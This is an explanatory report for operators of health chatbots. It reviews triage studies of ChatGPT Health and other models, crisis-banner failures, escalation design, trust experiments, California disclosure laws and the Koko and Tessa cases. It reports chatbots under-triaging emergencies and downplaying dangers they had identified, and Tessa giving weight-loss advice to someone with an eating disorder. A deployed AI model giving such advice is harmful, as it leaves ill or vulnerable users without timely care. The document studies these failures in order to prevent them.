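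The 52 percent miss rate does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in daily use. The 64 responses came from four written cases, each repeated 16 times. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer points out that the variations in each case mostly left the triage unchanged, so the study did not really run 960 separate tests. Adding the 128 textbook responses lowers the miss rate to 33 in 192, or 17 percent, but this is no better as an estimate because the researchers chose the mix of easy and hard emergencies.

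Another reviewer argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some will ask the chatbot anyway, and that at this scale even rare failures can cause harm.

The other main criticism concerns the prompt, which required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter from A to D using only the facts in the message and without asking questions. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argues that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that a single letter leaves out hedged advice, but argue that complete, well-organised case descriptions should make the test easier than real use.

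In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, 17 percent of responses to the four emergency cases under-triaged the patient. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with one letter, it was 21 percent.

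The 50 percent is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those free answers told the patient to get medical help the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the AI judges graded them as 24 to 48 hours. A doctor on the team also doubted that the asthma case, which produced most of the misses, had to count as an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues disagree, writing that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient.

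These criticisms weaken the number more than the warning behind it. In every format, the models' advice to the asthma patient without test results was less urgent in most runs than the original doctors wanted. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is reasonable, but it depends on users answering them, and many participants in the Oxford trial left out important facts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with several turns, in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance. That would give better evidence than either side has now.

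### Tests of later models

A later benchmark, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT's 8 percent is far below 52 percent, but the cases and scoring differed, so the gap does not show that triage has improved.

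None of these retests used ChatGPT Health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant misses fewer red flags than older models, based on in-house tests that the company has not published for outside review. Nick Tiller, who led a separate study of chatbots' health answers, said in WTOP's *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026) that the models he tested were already outdated, but he had not seen an audit of the current ones. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Until then, an operator's own tests before launch should include slow-moving emergencies such as the asthma attack.

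### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and ran each of the 14 versions 16 times. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions.

One scenario involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results. Those laboratory results give no information about whether he will harm himself. Every response still advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but only the banner offered him someone to talk to immediately.

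Mount Sinai quotes the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* support a weaker claim. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a suicide method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from one scenario. For passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up, it appeared in 2 of 32. The alerts are better described as erratic than inverted, which is still a serious problem because nobody can predict when the banner will appear.

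Several chatbots give weak crisis replies. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, graders found a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

An operator can make its crisis message more reliable by using a separate program to trigger it, one that reads only the user's words and ignores attached results. It can test this program by adding irrelevant material, such as a cholesterol result or a question about vitamins, to suicidal statements. The message should still appear every time. Showing a phone number does little harm, so the program can do it on slight evidence. Sending police or an ambulance to somebody's home can frighten or harm them, so a trained person should speak to the user first unless the danger is immediate.

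### Choosing triggers that work

A model's stated confidence is a poor trigger for sending users to a human. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots stated high confidence in about 96 percent of all responses. Of their 415 responses to emergency cases, 23 (5.5 percent) under-triaged the case. All 23 stated high confidence, so a service that escalated only when the model did not state high confidence would have caught none of them.

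The 5.5 percent figure is encouraging but uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 15.9 percent. Each chatbot received a single message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained every relevant fact, and few people in a crisis write like that. The clinicians who rated the cases agreed with each other only 63 percent of the time, and the doctors in Utah also often disagreed.

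Missing facts are probably a better sign of uncertainty. For each dangerous complaint, clinicians can list the facts that safe advice requires. If one is still missing after the AI has asked for it, the case goes to a human. For high potassium, the list would include kidney function, medicines and salt substitutes.

Conditional advice needs similar treatment. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60 percent of free-form answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". This is a sensible first reply, but it leaves the decision with a user who may fall asleep before checking. The app should ask for the reading and keep the case open. If the user does not reply within about 15 minutes, the app can send a reminder and then have a nurse phone.

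The Mount Sinai responses suggest one more trigger. In several of them, the AI correctly identified the danger in its explanation but played it down in its recommendation. A second program could compare the two and raise an alarm whenever the explanation mentions an emergency condition but the advice is to wait. None of the studies described here tested this idea, and it would not help when the AI fails to recognise the condition.

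### Why most alarms are false

Every trigger also flags some people who are safe, and because emergencies are rare, nearly all alarms can be false. If a service has 100,000 conversations, 100 of them true emergencies, and its detector is right 95 percent of the time for both emergencies and non-emergencies, it would catch 95 emergencies and raise 4,995 false alarms. About 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

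The detector flags 95 of the 100 emergencies and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,900 conversations, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 total alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 54.

The share of alarms that are real is *sp* ÷ [*sp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of conversations that are emergencies, *s* is the share of emergencies the detector flags, and *q* is the share of other conversations it does not flag. Here *p* is 0.001, and *s* and *q* are both 0.95. The result depends heavily on *p*. If the operator used the same detector only on conversations about chest pain, and 5 percent of those were emergencies, half of the alarms would be real.

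These alarms determine how many clinicians the service needs. If a nurse takes five minutes to deal with each one, 5,090 alarms take 424 hours. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would have about 509 alarms a day, which take 42 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts. Alarms need a prompt response, so the service also needs enough nurses for its busiest hours. An average of 21 alarms an hour keeps nearly two nurses busy around the clock, and if the evening peak is three times the average, the service needs at least six nurses then. With too few nurses, a person having a heart attack has to wait while they deal with less urgent cases, such as indigestion.

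False alarms also wear down the staff. A nurse who handles 96 alarms in a shift would see about two real emergencies, and seeing so many harmless cases makes it easier to dismiss the next alarm. If the app sends everyone it flags straight to hospital instead of to a nurse, 4,995 people make an unnecessary trip, and some will ignore the warning next time.

A second, cheaper check can remove most of the false alarms before a nurse sees them. For example, the app could ask each flagged user three fixed questions that take less than a minute to answer. Suppose this check keeps 95 percent of the real emergencies and clears 90 percent of the false alarms, whatever the first detector found:

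| | First detector alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that reach a nurse | 5,090 | About 590 |
| Real emergencies among them | 95 | About 90 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 15% |
| Emergencies that do not reach a nurse | 5 | About 10 |
| Nurse time | 424 hours | 49 hours |

The second check saves almost 90% of the nurses' time but doubles the number of emergencies that never reach them. To limit the harm, the system should skip the questions when there are obvious signs of an emergency, such as a stroke, and immediately tell the user to call an ambulance. It should treat a user who doesn't answer as a possible emergency, because a very ill person may be unable to respond. Users whose answers don't suggest an emergency should still be told clearly which symptoms need urgent care.

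### Where the user goes

The app has to send users to a person or service that can help before the harm occurs. If minutes matter, it should show one short instruction and a button that calls the local emergency number. It needs the user's location to choose the right number, since emergency numbers differ between countries. For suicidal thoughts, it can connect the user to a crisis line by phone or text.

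An on-call clinician suits cases where the danger is uncertain, such as the potassium result. The service should collect a phone number at sign-up so the clinician can call if the user stops replying. The clinician also needs the transcript so the user does not have to start again. An appointment is enough when the problem can wait for days, but the app should book it during the conversation, because telling the user to make one soon leaves them with the hardest part.

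Opening hours and cost can stop users from following a good recommendation. PBS reports that about 4 in 10 people who turned to AI for health wanted help outside normal business hours, and about 3 in 10 did not want to pay for a doctor's visit. An operator should check at launch, and regularly afterwards, that someone answers each phone number at night. It should show what the care will cost and offer a free option if there is one. Each destination also needs a backup, such as an open emergency department if the on-call clinician does not pick up within five minutes.

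### What people do after AI advice

KFF's early 2026 survey found that 42 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional, a figure that is widely repeated as though it covered health in general. Among people who had asked about mental health, 58 percent did not follow up. The two results are easy to mix up because 58 percent is also the share who did follow up about physical health. The physical health result is based on 407 people, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and the mental health result on 234 people, with a margin of 8 points.

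Younger people follow up less. In the same survey, 36 percent of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health in the past year. About 58 percent of those users, or 21 percent of all adults under 30, had not followed up afterward.

These figures do not show that AI kept anyone away from a doctor, since many users asked general questions and needed no appointment. An online survey of 2,093 UK adults, which Focaldata ran in March 2026, asked about this more directly (Research Live, *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*). King's College London reports that 21 percent had decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot said. This is a share of the people who had sought health advice from AI, not of the whole public (King's Health Partners, 2026). In the same group, 20 percent said the AI had not encouraged them to see a professional, though some people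 may have reported both.

Some of those people probably made the right decision. A chatbot that persuades someone with a cold to stay at home saves them a trip and frees an appointment. The survey did not assess who needed care, so its results don't distinguish these people from those whom a chatbot wrongly reassured.

The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) takes a more relaxed view, noting that about 8 in 10 US adults still sought health information from a professional in the past year. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure includes people who never use AI and people who saw a doctor about one problem but relied on a chatbot for another.

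### Finding out whether the user arrived

A service can record that it told a user to go to hospital and still not know whether she went. Suppose it flags 95 of 100 emergencies and 80 percent of those users reach care, which is 76 people. Flagging 99 emergencies instead would get about three more people to care. Raising the share who go from 80 to 90 percent would get nine or ten more there. Help with transport or a call from a nurse may therefore do more good than a better model.

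The simplest way to find out whether a user followed a referral is to ask. If the app sends the woman with high potassium for an urgent repeat test at seven on Friday evening, it can message her at nine to ask whether she has had it. If she says no or does not reply, a nurse phones. For a less urgent referral, a message after the appointment is enough. With the user's consent, the service can also get confirmation from the clinic or from her connected health record. This confirmation is more reliable than her memory, but it will not cover a visit to an unconnected hospital.

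The operator should not assume that people who do not reply are safe. Suppose 60 of the 95 reply and 54 of them say they reached care. The operator might report 90 percent (54 of 60). But if none of the other 35 reached care, the true share is 57 percent, and if all of them did, it is 94 percent. Phoning even some of the 35 would narrow that range.

The five emergencies that the detector missed are harder to find because no alarm prompted anyone to follow them up. They are among 94,910 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one. The operator can improve those odds by messaging users whose risk scores fell just below the threshold. It can also ask every returning user whether they have needed urgent care since they last used the app, and have a clinician read the earlier conversation if they say yes.

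## Measuring trust and telling users what was checked

A user may ignore good advice from the AI and act on bad advice. To detect this, operators often ask users whether they trust the service, but what users say can be quite different from what they do. Neither measure shows whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that they follow the service's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

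The woman with a potassium level of 5.8 might tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI with her health, then put off her repeat test because a chatbot told her to wait. The delay would do her no harm if the chatbot was right but could kill her if it was wrong, and the poll would record the same distrust either way.

### What people say and what they do

In KFF's winter 2026 poll, 69 percent of adults who had used AI for physical health said they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of adults who had not. The poll cannot show whether using AI builds trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

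The public seems more sceptical in Pew's surveys. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found that people who use chatbots for health information are more likely to call it convenient than accurate. Only 18 percent rated it extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive's brief on the October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults.

Much of the gap between 69 and 18 percent probably comes from the response options, since it takes less to trust a tool "a fair amount" than to call it "very accurate". The choice of threshold makes a large difference in KFF's own poll, where 92 percent of physical health users were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers but only 19 percent were very satisfied. An operator could truthfully advertise the 92 percent, but a buyer would learn very little from it.

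*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 34 percent of whom use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47 percent find the information extremely or very helpful, 48 percent somewhat helpful, and 5 percent not very or not at all helpful. People can find an answer helpful without thinking it highly accurate, for example when it gives them questions to take to a doctor.

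People's confidence in their ability to judge chatbot information seems to be growing. In KFF's June 2024 poll, 56 percent of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56 percent were confident that they could do so with health information. The wording may have changed, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69 percent were confident, compared with 51 percent of others. These polls did not test whether confident people were better at telling true from false information.

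People may also act against the concerns they report. In KFF's winter poll, 65 percent of the adults who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool said they were concerned about the privacy of that information. An operator that had asked only about privacy might have expected most of these adults to withhold it.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested how people respond when they are told that AI helped to write medical advice. Its 2,280 participants all read the same four short exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A third were told that the answers came from a doctor, a third that they came from AI, and a third that AI and a doctor had produced them together. In fact, ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the answers and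 a doctor had edited and checked them.

The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. In both, people rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. Adding a doctor to the AI label didn't change these ratings. All three groups found the answers equally easy to understand.

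The effects were small. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. In the first study, *d* for reliability was 0.28 between the doctor and AI labels, and 0.29 between the doctor label and the combined one. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.28 means that a random person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label made no difference. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI, with a *d* of at least 0.31.

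Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024 preprint, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). They took 150 questions that doctors had answered for the public on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors then rated the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers chose 30 answers by doctors, 30 AI answers with high accuracy and 30 with low accuracy, and ran three experiments with about 100 people each, in which every participant read 10 answers.

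In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right between 50 and 53 percent of the time. They were about as confident when they guessed wrongly as when they guessed correctly. In the second experiment, people rated the answers without any information about who had written them:

| Who wrote the answer | Share who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Tendency to follow it (1–5) |
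|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers (*d* of roughly 0.4, calculated from the published averages). The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors', but that difference could be due to chance.

The low-accuracy group of AI answers includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, because an answer could count as low accuracy if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe". The doctors' own answers were hasty posts on a website, some with spelling mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a doctor who had taken time over a reply.

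### How both results can hold

Reis and colleagues measured how people feel about AI as a source by changing only the label on the text. Shekar and colleagues hid the source and varied the text, so their experiment measured how people judge a text on its own. People can prefer doctors when they know the source and still be impressed by fluent AI text when they don't. Participants in the second experiment also found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, whether or not the AI was accurate.

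The third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, which combined the two methods, supports this explanation. People saw one of three labels, "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI", chosen at random. They trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named only a doctor, as in the German team's studies. The doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the low-accuracy answers, but the experiment, with about 100 people, was too small to rule out a modest effect.

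Neither experiment found a label that makes people better at recognising wrong advice. A doctor had checked all the advice in the Reis studies, so people who were less willing to follow it because of the AI label were making a mistake. An operator that adds "AI can make mistakes" to every answer could also make users rely less on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Both experiments used text from models that companies have long since replaced. Newer models write at least as fluently, so people are probably no better now at telling AI answers from a doctor's. Attitudes to the AI label could have changed more, because many more people now use AI for health.

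### The "AI nurse" experiment

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) is the best recent test of the source label. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient received advice. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the advice came from a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

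People still found the human nurse's advice the most credible, rating it 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They also rated the human nurse as more competent than the AI nurse (*d* = 0.58). The two AI sources did not differ significantly, so describing the AI as a medical specialist gave it no overall advantage.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Half of the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency department with chest discomfort. The others read advice that was also accurate but more surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for a question about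 diet and cholesterol.

People therefore seem to judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe, which is a poor guide to whether the advice is correct. The woman with high potassium feels well, so "wait until Monday" may sound sensible to her and "go to hospital tonight" like an overreaction. If the urgent advice is correct, the app has to explain that high potassium can disturb the heart without causing symptoms first.

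People who were more sceptical of medicine, for example those who believed they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, and did not appear for ChatGPT. But Landrum and colleagues cite research that links this kind of scepticism to having no regular doctor and delaying care. A medical-sounding name could therefore raise trust most among people who have nobody to correct the AI's mistakes.

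The participants judged advice to a fictional patient, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly say where the advice came from. In a live service, some users would not notice the label. About 10 percent of the people who finished the second Reis study named the wrong source, which gives an idea of how many users might miss it.

### Does a clinician's involvement change what people do?

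In a 2026 survey in *JAMA Network Open*, a clinician's presence increased people's likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4 percent, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). The AI's accuracy mattered more than any other factor surveyed, and FDA approval also increased confidence.

This seems to conflict with the finding that adding a doctor to the AI label did not help. The results may differ because the studies gave the clinician different roles. In the survey, people chose between descriptions of visits, some with a clinician present. In the second Reis study, the combined label described "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which puts the AI first and the doctor in a supporting role. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human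 and AI more when the researchers assured them that a human would always make the decision.

Doctors can also lose trust by saying they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor described either as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or with no mention of AI. The doctor scored 3.88 on trustworthiness when AI was not mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 even when the doctor used AI only for administration, and to about 3.15 when the doctor used it for diagnosis or treatment.

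All of these results are opinions or imagined choices. The closest measure of behaviour is a small test at the end of the second Reis study, in which participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. They did not know the link was fictitious. About 19.3 percent saved it in the doctor group, 18.5 percent in the AI group and 22.9 percent in the combined group, which was told that a licensed doctor reviewed every response. By a rough calculation, even the largest gap, between the AI and combined groups, could easily be chance. People who rated the answers more highly were more likely to save the link, but the label made no clear difference.

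None of these studies followed real patients to see whether a clinician's involvement made them use a service more or follow its advice more often. Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study of AMIE had no comparison group, so its results cannot show this either. Operators should therefore be sceptical of sales claims that clinician review improves adherence.

The operator could test how users respond to being told that a doctor reviewed an answer. If a doctor does review each answer, the app could show half of its users "A doctor reviewed this answer" and the other half the same fact in more detail, then compare how many in each group get the repeat blood test. Both versions would have to be true. To measure the effect of the review itself, the operator would need to vary whether a doctor reviews the answer, which is acceptable only for low-risk functions that it would be willing to release without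 review.

### Do users check less when a doctor has checked?

A notice that a doctor has checked an answer could make users less careful. The woman might stop comparing the app's figures with her laboratory report, or not mention her salt substitute because she assumes the doctor would have asked. The trials of automation bias suggest that reviewers will miss some errors, and if she is less careful, she would be less likely to catch them herself.

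None of the experiments described above provides good evidence on this. They measured whether people believed the advice or said they would follow it, but not whether they looked for mistakes in it. The Reis results give a slight reason to doubt the effect, since people did not find advice with the combined label more reliable than advice from AI alone. But users may trust "a doctor checked this" much more than "AI with a doctor's revisions", and someone who is ill may want reassurance more than a study volunteer does.

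Before launch, an operator can plant errors that a careful user could spot, to test whether a notice that a doctor checked the app's explanation makes people less likely to catch them. Participants receive a laboratory report and an explanation that gives the wrong unit or leaves out one of their medicines. Half of them also see the notice. The operator counts how many open the report, question the explanation or add the missing medicine, and afterwards tells all participants what was wrong. If 50 percent of people catch the error without the notice, the test needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent among those who see it.

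If the notice does make people careless, the operator should ask them about something they know and the doctor doesn't, which is more useful than a general request to check everything. For example, the notice could say, "Dr Lee has read this answer but does not know what you have eaten. Do you use a salt substitute?"

### Measuring calibrated trust

To measure calibrated trust, an operator can subtract the share of incorrect advice that users follow from the share of correct advice that they follow. The larger the difference, the better users tell the two apart. The difference is zero if they follow everything or choose at random, and it reaches 100 percentage points only if they follow all of the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice.

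Shekar and colleagues found a poor result: people were almost as likely to say they would follow low-accuracy AI answers as accurate ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their tendency to follow the advice at an average of 4.00 for accurate answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy ones. The 0.15-point gap was not statistically significant. These ratings measured intentions, so an operator should measure users' decisions instead.

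The next table uses invented results for three versions of the blood-test app. Each gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are wrong.

| Version | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap | Wrong advice acted on | Correct advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 40 cases | 95 cases |
| "AI can make mistakes" | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 30 cases | 285 cases |
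| A specific fact to check | 88% | 50% | 38 points | 25 cases | 114 cases |

The general warning prevents 10 people from acting on wrong advice but leads 190 more to ignore correct advice. A survey would show that trust has fallen, and a manager might take this as a sign of healthy caution. The specific check prevents more people from acting on wrong advice and leads far fewer to ignore correct advice. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the advice, because ignoring a correct "go to hospital tonight" is far worse than ignoring a correct "this can wait".

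Another reason the test has to include both advice to seek care and advice to wait is that people may follow one more often than the other. Suppose they follow 90 percent of advice to seek care and 60 percent of advice to wait, whether or not it is correct. If all the correct advice in the test is to seek care and all the wrong advice is to wait, they will follow correct advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice, even though they cannot recognise an error. The operator therefore needs correct and incorrect examples of each. The test should also mix advice that sounds obvious with advice that doesn't, given how people responded to surprising advice in the "AI nurse" experiment.

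Some people would have made the same choice without the app. To separate them out, the operator can ask each participant for a decision before and after the advice. It then counts how many people who began with the right decision changed it after wrong advice, and how many who began with the wrong decision kept it after correct advice. Asking for a decision first may make people stick to their own view more than they would in normal use. A control group without the app avoids this problem but needs more participants.

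Small tests of trust also give imprecise results. If 180 of 200 people follow correct advice and 160 of another 200 follow wrong advice, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points.

After launch, when clinicians reviewing cases find an error, the operator can correct the advice and then immediately ask the affected users what they did. The errors found this way will tend to be ones that clinicians notice easily. Users may notice those more easily too, so the figures from live use will probably overstate how well users spot errors.

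### What California requires

Two California laws restrict how services describe the roles of AI and clinicians. Assembly Bill 3030 covers health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The provider must tell the patient that generative AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments or bills need no notice.

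The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) exempts any message that a human licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), takes this to mean review before the message is sent. On that reading, neither review after release nor sampled review qualifies, so a clinic that samples 10 percent of its AI messages has to put the notice on all of them.

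The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message but sets no standard for how carefully. A doctor who spends 20 seconds on a draft appears to qualify as much as one who compares it with the transcript. The patient may then receive an AI-written message under a doctor's name with no mention of AI. The Medical Board of California (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients about AI either, though other laws may.

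Many consumer services probably fall outside AB 3030. A technology company whose chatbot answers the public without a clinician's involvement is not obviously a clinic or a doctor's office, though a service that employs doctors to treat patients probably is. The services with the least clinical supervision may therefore have the weakest duty to disclose that lack of supervision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* adds that the law may indirectly affect developers, since clinics will need tools that can show the notice.

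Assembly Bill 489 covers developers as well as clinics. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) includes the version that became law in October 2025. Since January 2026, companies may not use terms or letters in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce this, and each use counts as a separate violation. An app with both "Dr" and "MD" in its name would clearly violate the law. "AI nurse" is less clear, because it includes "AI" but also uses a protected title. The experiment with 1,502 adults found no overall gain in trust from that name, so an operator has little reason to take the legal risk.

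A further California bill, AB 1979, was still before a Senate committee in July, so operators should check its current status. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July version would apply the state's medical confidentiality law to companies that offer consumers health chatbots for managing their health information or treating a condition. It would also bar clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Opponents argue that the bill fails to distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them.

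### Three claims about doctors

Companies have commercial reasons to mention doctors in their marketing. An operator can test each claim about a doctor's involvement by asking what the doctor read, when, and whether the doctor could change what the user received. The operator should then put the answers beside the advice, because few people read the terms of service. The notices below are suggestions for the invented blood-test app.

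**"Doctor-reviewed"** suggests to most people that a doctor read the answer in front of them. It is accurate only for review before release. A review of the user's records alone, as on Verily Me, would not justify it. If a doctor did approve the answer, the app could say:

> AI drafted this answer. Dr Lee, who is licensed in California, read it together with your conversation and approved it before we sent it. Dr Lee has not examined you or seen a kidney test.

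The second half of the notice tells the user what the review could not cover, and she may be able to supply it. If the doctor saw only a summary, the notice has to say that instead. With sampled review, the honest version is much less attractive:

> AI wrote this answer and no doctor has read it. Doctors later check about one in ten answers to find faults in the service.

**"Doctor-designed"** describes work that happened before the user arrived, such as the scoring guides that OpenAI's physicians help to write. The operator needs a record of what its doctors did and which version of the AI they tested. An accurate notice would be:

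> Doctors helped write the questions this AI asks, and tested the current version in September 2026. No doctor reads your conversation or the advice you get.

If the supplier changes the model in October, the statement that doctors tested it is out of date until they test it again. An operator that cannot keep this statement current should remove it.

**"Doctors available"** can be true and still mislead, because a user may think that somebody is watching and will step in if she is in danger. It also depends on the time of day. The app needs to show opening hours, cost and a waiting time taken from its own records:

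> You are talking to an AI, and no doctor is watching this chat. You can message a doctor from 8 am to 10 pm for $30. Nine in ten people get a reply within 20 minutes. If you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe, call 911 now.

At 11 pm, the app should replace its offer of a doctor with "No doctor is on duty until 8 am" and show the nearest open alternative. The daytime notice would be false if it stayed up overnight.

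Plain notices like these may reduce users' trust in the operator. In the second Reis study, people were less willing to follow sound advice when they knew that AI had helped to write it, even if a doctor had revised it. An operator whose doctors approve every answer could use the AB 3030 exemption to avoid disclosing the AI's role. Users would then probably follow more of the correct advice, which is the best argument for not disclosing it. But they would probably also follow more of the wrong advice, and those who found out later could reasonably feel deceived. A better way to recover some of the lost trust is to emphasise the doctor's decision, as long as the doctor has enough time and authority to make one.

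The operator should also test whether people understand the notice. Testers can ask participants, after they read an answer, whether a doctor reviewed it before they saw it and whether anyone will notice if they get worse overnight. If 170 out of 200 answer correctly, the share of all users who understand is probably between 79 and 89 percent, so at least one in ten would misunderstand who is looking after them. If most of the mistaken users believe that a doctor is watching, the notice needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

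## Preventing and handling damage to reputation

An accurate notice about a doctor's role does little to protect an operator's reputation if the service later fails in public. Some health services that used AI have lost trust by giving dangerous answers. Others have lost it in ways that medical testing would not have predicted, such as by issuing an overconfident press release or sending a customer list to an advertiser.

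### Six cases

Koko ran an online service in which volunteers sent supportive messages to people in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had helped write about 30,000 messages to roughly 4,000 people, with volunteers supervising. He wrote that recipients rated these messages more highly, but that the effect disappeared once people learned a machine had helped, so Koko had withdrawn the feature. The announcement led critics to accuse Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris disputed this, saying that users had known about the feature while it was live.

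The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, planned to close its helpline on 1 June 2023 and keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline's staff had recently unionised. Researchers had designed Tessa with pre-written replies and tested it in a trial with 700 women. In late May, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted that Tessa had advised her to lose weight by cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline on 30 May. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to it. The charity said it had not been consulted, while Cass said its contract allowed the change.

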